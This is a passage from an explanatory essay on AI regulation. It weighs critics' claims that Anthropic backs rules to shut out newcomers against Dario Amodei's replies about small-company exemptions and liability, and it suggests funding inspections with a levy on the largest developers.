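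The timing is suggestive, but companies that raise money this often are usually near a share sale whenever they announce anything. Anthropic also announced its November delay after selling its shares, when it no longer needed to attract buyers for that sale. This weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still had a share price to support.

Some critics accuse leading companies of wanting regulation because it keeps others out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued after the second essay that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected, Freedom Bunker reported, that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but did not discuss controlling the officials who would have power over it. A speed limit could also help the leaders by letting them all spend less on the race while keeping their positions.

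Amodei answered the charge in August, saying that everything depends on what a regulation contains (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. In his November essay, he also opposed weakening AI companies' liability for harm they cause, and wanted states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be more likely to ask for a single lenient law and protection from lawsuits.

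These exemptions protect only companies that stay small. A newcomer building a frontier model would still have to meet the same rules as Anthropic, with less money and fewer lawyers. If each additional developer adds to the danger, making entry harder may be partly desirable, but it would also protect existing developers' profits. Congress could reduce that advantage by funding the inspections with a levy on the largest developers.
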